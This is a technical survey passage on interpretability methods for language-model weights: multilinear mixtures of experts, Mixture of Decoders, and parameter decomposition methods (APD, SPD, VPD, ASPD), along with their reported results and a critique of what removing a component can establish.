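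and nobody ever has to multiply the tensor out. With 256 experts in every block, a GPT-2 model needs 57 million feed-forward parameters in this form, compared with 14.5 billion for separate matrices. A second version uses a tensor ring.

An expert is a slice of the tensor, not a CP component. All experts share the same $R$ components, and row $n$ of the factor $p$ holds the strengths with which expert $n$ uses them. A change of basis at a bond of the tensor ring leaves every expert's matrix unchanged, so gauge freedom is not a problem here. One could still mix the expert matrices with one another and undo the mixing in the coefficients. The gate rules out most such mixtures because it requires coefficients that are sparse, non-negative and sum to one, and the new coefficients would usually not meet all three conditions.

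To test whether experts specialise, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* fine-tuned two image models, CLIP and DINO, to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It then set each expert's matrix to zero in turn and recorded the fraction of its accuracy that each class lost. Removing an ideal expert would reduce one class's accuracy to zero and leave the other 999 unchanged. The paper's polysemanticity score is the distance between the measured losses and this ideal. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts grew from 32 to 1,024.

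Part of this trend follows from the number of experts. If every class depends on some expert, 32 experts must cover about 31 classes each on average, whereas 1,024 experts could cover one each. The score also penalises weak effects, not only unspecific ones. An expert whose removal reduces one class's accuracy by 10 per cent and affects nothing else scores 0.9, which is worse than the 0.5 for an expert whose removal eliminates one class's accuracy and halves another's.

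A harder problem is that the gate alone can produce a perfect score. Suppose all experts had the same matrix and the gate sent expert 5 every picture of a goldfish and no other pictures. The gate would not affect normal operation, since the coefficients sum to one. But zeroing expert 5 would remove the output for goldfish and for no other class, so the expert would look perfectly specialised even though its weights are the same as the other experts'. Replacing its matrix with the average of the others would be a better test.

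The paper's other intervention corrects a bias in a classifier of celebrity photographs. The classifier, which has 128 experts in its last layer, identified hair colour correctly for only 41 per cent of blond men. The researchers averaged the gate coefficients over training images of blond men, then raised the "blond" score of any image in proportion to how closely its coefficients matched this average. Accuracy on blond men rose to 85 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9 to 94.9 per cent. The correction uses only the gate's coefficients, so this result too is evidence about the gate rather than the expert matrices.

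The evidence from language models consists of examples. In a GPT-2 model with these layers, one expert was most active on compound adjectives and another on comparison operators. The model's validation loss was 2.893, compared with 2.876 for an ordinary model of the same size.

The layer averages the outputs of its experts instead of drawing one of them, and training doesn't fit a model in which the expert is a hidden cause of the data. These are reasons not to treat the gate's coefficients as the probabilities of a discrete latent variable, even though the coefficients are non-negative and sum to one.

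### Replacing a dense layer

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, applied a similar idea to existing language models. Their Mixture of Decoders is a new layer trained to reproduce the outputs of a trained feed-forward layer. It computes hidden units $h_j$ in the usual way and then applies experts of the form

$$W_{njo} = c_{no}\, d_{jo}, \qquad y_o = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_{no}\Big)\Big(\sum_j h_j d_{jo}\Big)$$

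All experts share the matrix $d$, and expert $n$ multiplies output coordinate $o$ by $c_{no}$. If none of these numbers is zero, every expert's matrix has the same rank as $d$. The gate keeps the $K$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

This is a CP decomposition with one component per output coordinate, an odd case for the uniqueness theorems. GPT-2's layers have 768 components and 21,490 experts. The output factor is the identity matrix, so Kruskal's condition holds unless the other two factors are very degenerate. When it holds, the components are unique, but each one only represents an output coordinate, and nobody tries to interpret them. People interpret the experts instead, which are slices of the tensor rather than components.

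Oldfield and colleagues tested the Mixture of Decoders layer in four models, the largest of which was Llama-3.2-3B, where they used 86,015 experts. They compared it with transcoders, which are wide replacement layers with only a few hidden units active at a time. With about the same number of parameters, the Mixture of Decoders kept the language model's loss closer to its original value at every level of sparsity, and its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller.

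They measured interpretability in two ways, using layers with 32 active experts:

- Probing tested how well a single expert's gate score predicts a known property of a text, such as whether a news article is about sport. The best experts did about as well as the best transcoder units over 34 tasks.
- Steering amplified one expert at a time while the model continued the words "Let's talk about". Two language models graded the results for a shared theme and for fluency, and again the scores were similar to those of transcoders.

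Experts fit better than transcoder units but are harder to interpret. A transcoder unit always writes the same direction to the output, so one description of its effect holds for every input. An expert applies a whole matrix to all the hidden units, so what it writes depends on the rest of the input, and we learn much less about what it does from knowing which texts activate it. One expert in each layer also tends to become shared and perform a common transformation, though the layer can be trained without it with a small loss of accuracy.

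Neither of these designs involved decomposing a weight tensor from ordinary training. Whatever specialisation the factors showed came from training them together with a sparse gate.

### Choosing components by what can be removed

Parameter decomposition writes the weights of an ordinary trained network as a sum of signed components, as the singular value decomposition does, but chooses the components so that each input needs only a few.

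Suppose a layer's weight matrix is the 2 × 2 identity and only one of its two inputs is nonzero at a time. We can write the identity as the sum of a component for input 1 and a component for input 2, and then on any input we can delete one of them without changing the output. We can also write it as the sum of two components along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), but then we need both for every nonzero input. Both splits have zero reconstruction error, so the first is better only by the new criterion.

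When the weights are the identity, the data determine which components the criterion selects. If the inputs were always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), it would select the diagonals. If the inputs were spread evenly over all directions, it would not favor any direction. The components therefore depend on both the weights and the texts, much as the axes in independent component analysis depend on the data not being Gaussian.

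Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each of its components has an entry for every weight in the network. Training minimises three losses:

- **Faithfulness** is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** is the change in output when only a few components are used. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the $k$ with the largest estimates and runs the network on their sum.
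- **Simplicity** is a penalty on the singular values of the active components, which favours matrices of low rank.

In one toy test, a network compresses five inputs into two hidden dimensions, which works because few inputs are active at once. Its weight matrix has rank 2, so a singular value decomposition can return at most two components. The correct decomposition is known to have five, one for each input, and APD found all of them.

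APD has two practical problems. Its components are as large as the network, so 10,000 components of a model with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. It is also sensitive to its settings. If $k$ is smaller than the number of mechanisms an input really uses, for example, the method has to merge some of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives these problems as its motivation. Its method, SPD, works as follows:

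1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces.
2. For every input, a separate network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each piece.
3. It multiplies each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1, runs the network with these altered weights and penalises any change in the output.
4. It also penalises the importances themselves, so that as many as possible fall to zero.

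A piece with $g = 1$ always stays in full, and a piece with $g = 0$ can shrink by any amount. SPD does not require choosing $k$. The paper reports that SPD recovers the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately than APD, whose components tended to be too small.

The random numbers in step 3 matter because some components cancel. In the two-component approximation of $x^2y$, the components were huge and nearly opposite. If the output on some input doesn't depend on their sum, deleting both has no effect, but deleting only one ruins the output. SPD's criterion counts both as important on that input, so SPD penalizes such pairs.

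*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a small transformer trained on induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". SPD found the expected two steps, in which the model first records which token preceded each position and then copies the token that followed the earlier "A". According to the paper, the right answer is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and the evidence comes largely from ablations.

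### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

VPD, a 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues, extends SPD to all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of their 67-million-parameter language model. Its main addition to the random removals is an adversarial search, which uses gradient ascent to look for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. VPD trains the decomposition to withstand that removal.

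VPD also penalises pieces that are important on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input's dot product with the piece was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative. A non-negative coefficient would have prevented this, but the frequency penalty is meant to separate the two computations without restricting signs. The fifth loss keeps the remainder small, which is the difference between each matrix and the sum of its pieces.

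Of the 38,912 pieces allowed, 9,972 stayed in use. On average, 205 were important at any one position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on different selections of these pieces. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
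| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces removed at random and in part | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The few pieces marked as important perform like a model at an early stage of training. An adversarial search does much more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some "unimportant" pieces are therefore very important in combination.

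The number of pieces is less arbitrary than in a CP decomposition, where the researcher has to choose it. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use every time, whereas transcoders used almost every unit they were given. (This comparison and the count of 9,972 used slightly different definitions of "in use".)

In the second attention layer, VPD found a query piece that all heads share and that is important at 97 per cent of positions. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads, while removing other query pieces had little effect. No query or key piece in that layer was confined to one head, so the computation VPD found isn't divided by head, even though heads are a natural mode of the attention weights.

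In another test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a component that is active where an emoticon begins, to make the model follow a colon with the letter "o". They compared this with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this task. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports better results after restricting fine-tuning to the one component whose description mentioned only German.

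### What removing a component can establish

If removing the query piece reduces attention to recent tokens and removing neighbouring pieces doesn't, then the query piece matters for that behaviour. Inspection alone can't establish this, because a direction can respond to a topic without affecting anything later in the network.

But a specific effect doesn't single out one decomposition. The LoRA in the emoticon test was not part of any decomposition, yet it changed one behaviour and left most others unchanged. Removing groups of components is even less informative about the individual ones. For the identity matrix, removing both components of one decomposition has the same effect as removing both components of the other.

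Redundancy causes a different ambiguity. If two components do the same job and either is sufficient, removing just one has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. VPD would show that at least one is needed, but it could mark either one as important and the other as dispensable, because either choice meets its criterion.

Removing a component does not show that it is a latent variable, because removal doesn't test whether the observed words are independent given the component or whether the component helped to generate the text. VPD's importances also can't be read as the probabilities of a discrete variable, since about 200 pieces are important at once and the importances don't sum to one.

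### Objections from work on larger models

The linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD paper, calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) disagrees, arguing that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses. It also argues that a training signal from the model's final output is too indirect for a matrix deep inside a large network.

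Their alternative, ASPD, trains the weight components together with a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. Each component is active exactly when its matching activation feature is. The active components must reproduce the weight matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through later layers.

Both methods were tested on one matrix in each of three models. The intruder test works like the word-intrusion task, except that a language model picks out the one text in five that belongs to a different component. The editing test removes the components that most affect a chosen activation feature and measures how much that feature changes relative to other features. It then compares this result with the effect of removing random components.

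| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder accuracy (chance is 0.20) | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing precision (random removal is 1) | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were no easier to recognise than chance. Counting a component as active only when its importance exceeded a threshold, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, didn't help there. Adding the local training signal to VPD raised its intruder scores only slightly. These are poor results for a method that is supposed to be ready for large models, although they come from a competing team and cover a single matrix per model. The editing test also measures success by the features of a sparse autoencoder, and ASPD was trained alongside one. (Cao and colleagues did use a separate autoencoder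 for the test.)

The objection that weights alone don't determine the components applies fully to a singular value decomposition of the weights, but only partly to VPD, which chooses its components by their effects on real text. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also argue against methods like ASPD. One could invent a component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and mark only that component as important. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the components would reveal nothing about the network. They rule this out by requiring that unimportant components can be removed in any combination, because any invented components that remained would interfere.

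ASPD only checks the output with all inactive components removed together, and its components don't have to sum to the weight matrix. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's extra losses but left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. ASPD can't become a complete lookup table, because it has a limited number of components and has to match the matrix's own output. It could still split one mechanism into several narrow ones.

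The adversary's success shows that VPD doesn't fully meet its own requirement either. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from many pieces that are hardly involved. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone would realistically make. That may be enough for editing a model, but it is weaker support for calling the pieces the network's real mechanisms. They concede that they don't know how much robustness is necessary.

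ASPD has produced one detailed result on a known circuit, the heads that GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of the model's matrices into 442,368 components. Deleting one pair of query and key components from a head largely removed its attention to the repeated name, which is that head's known function. In another head, they found a component for the token after any name, but not the expected one for "the token after John". Several similar components remain partly unexplained.
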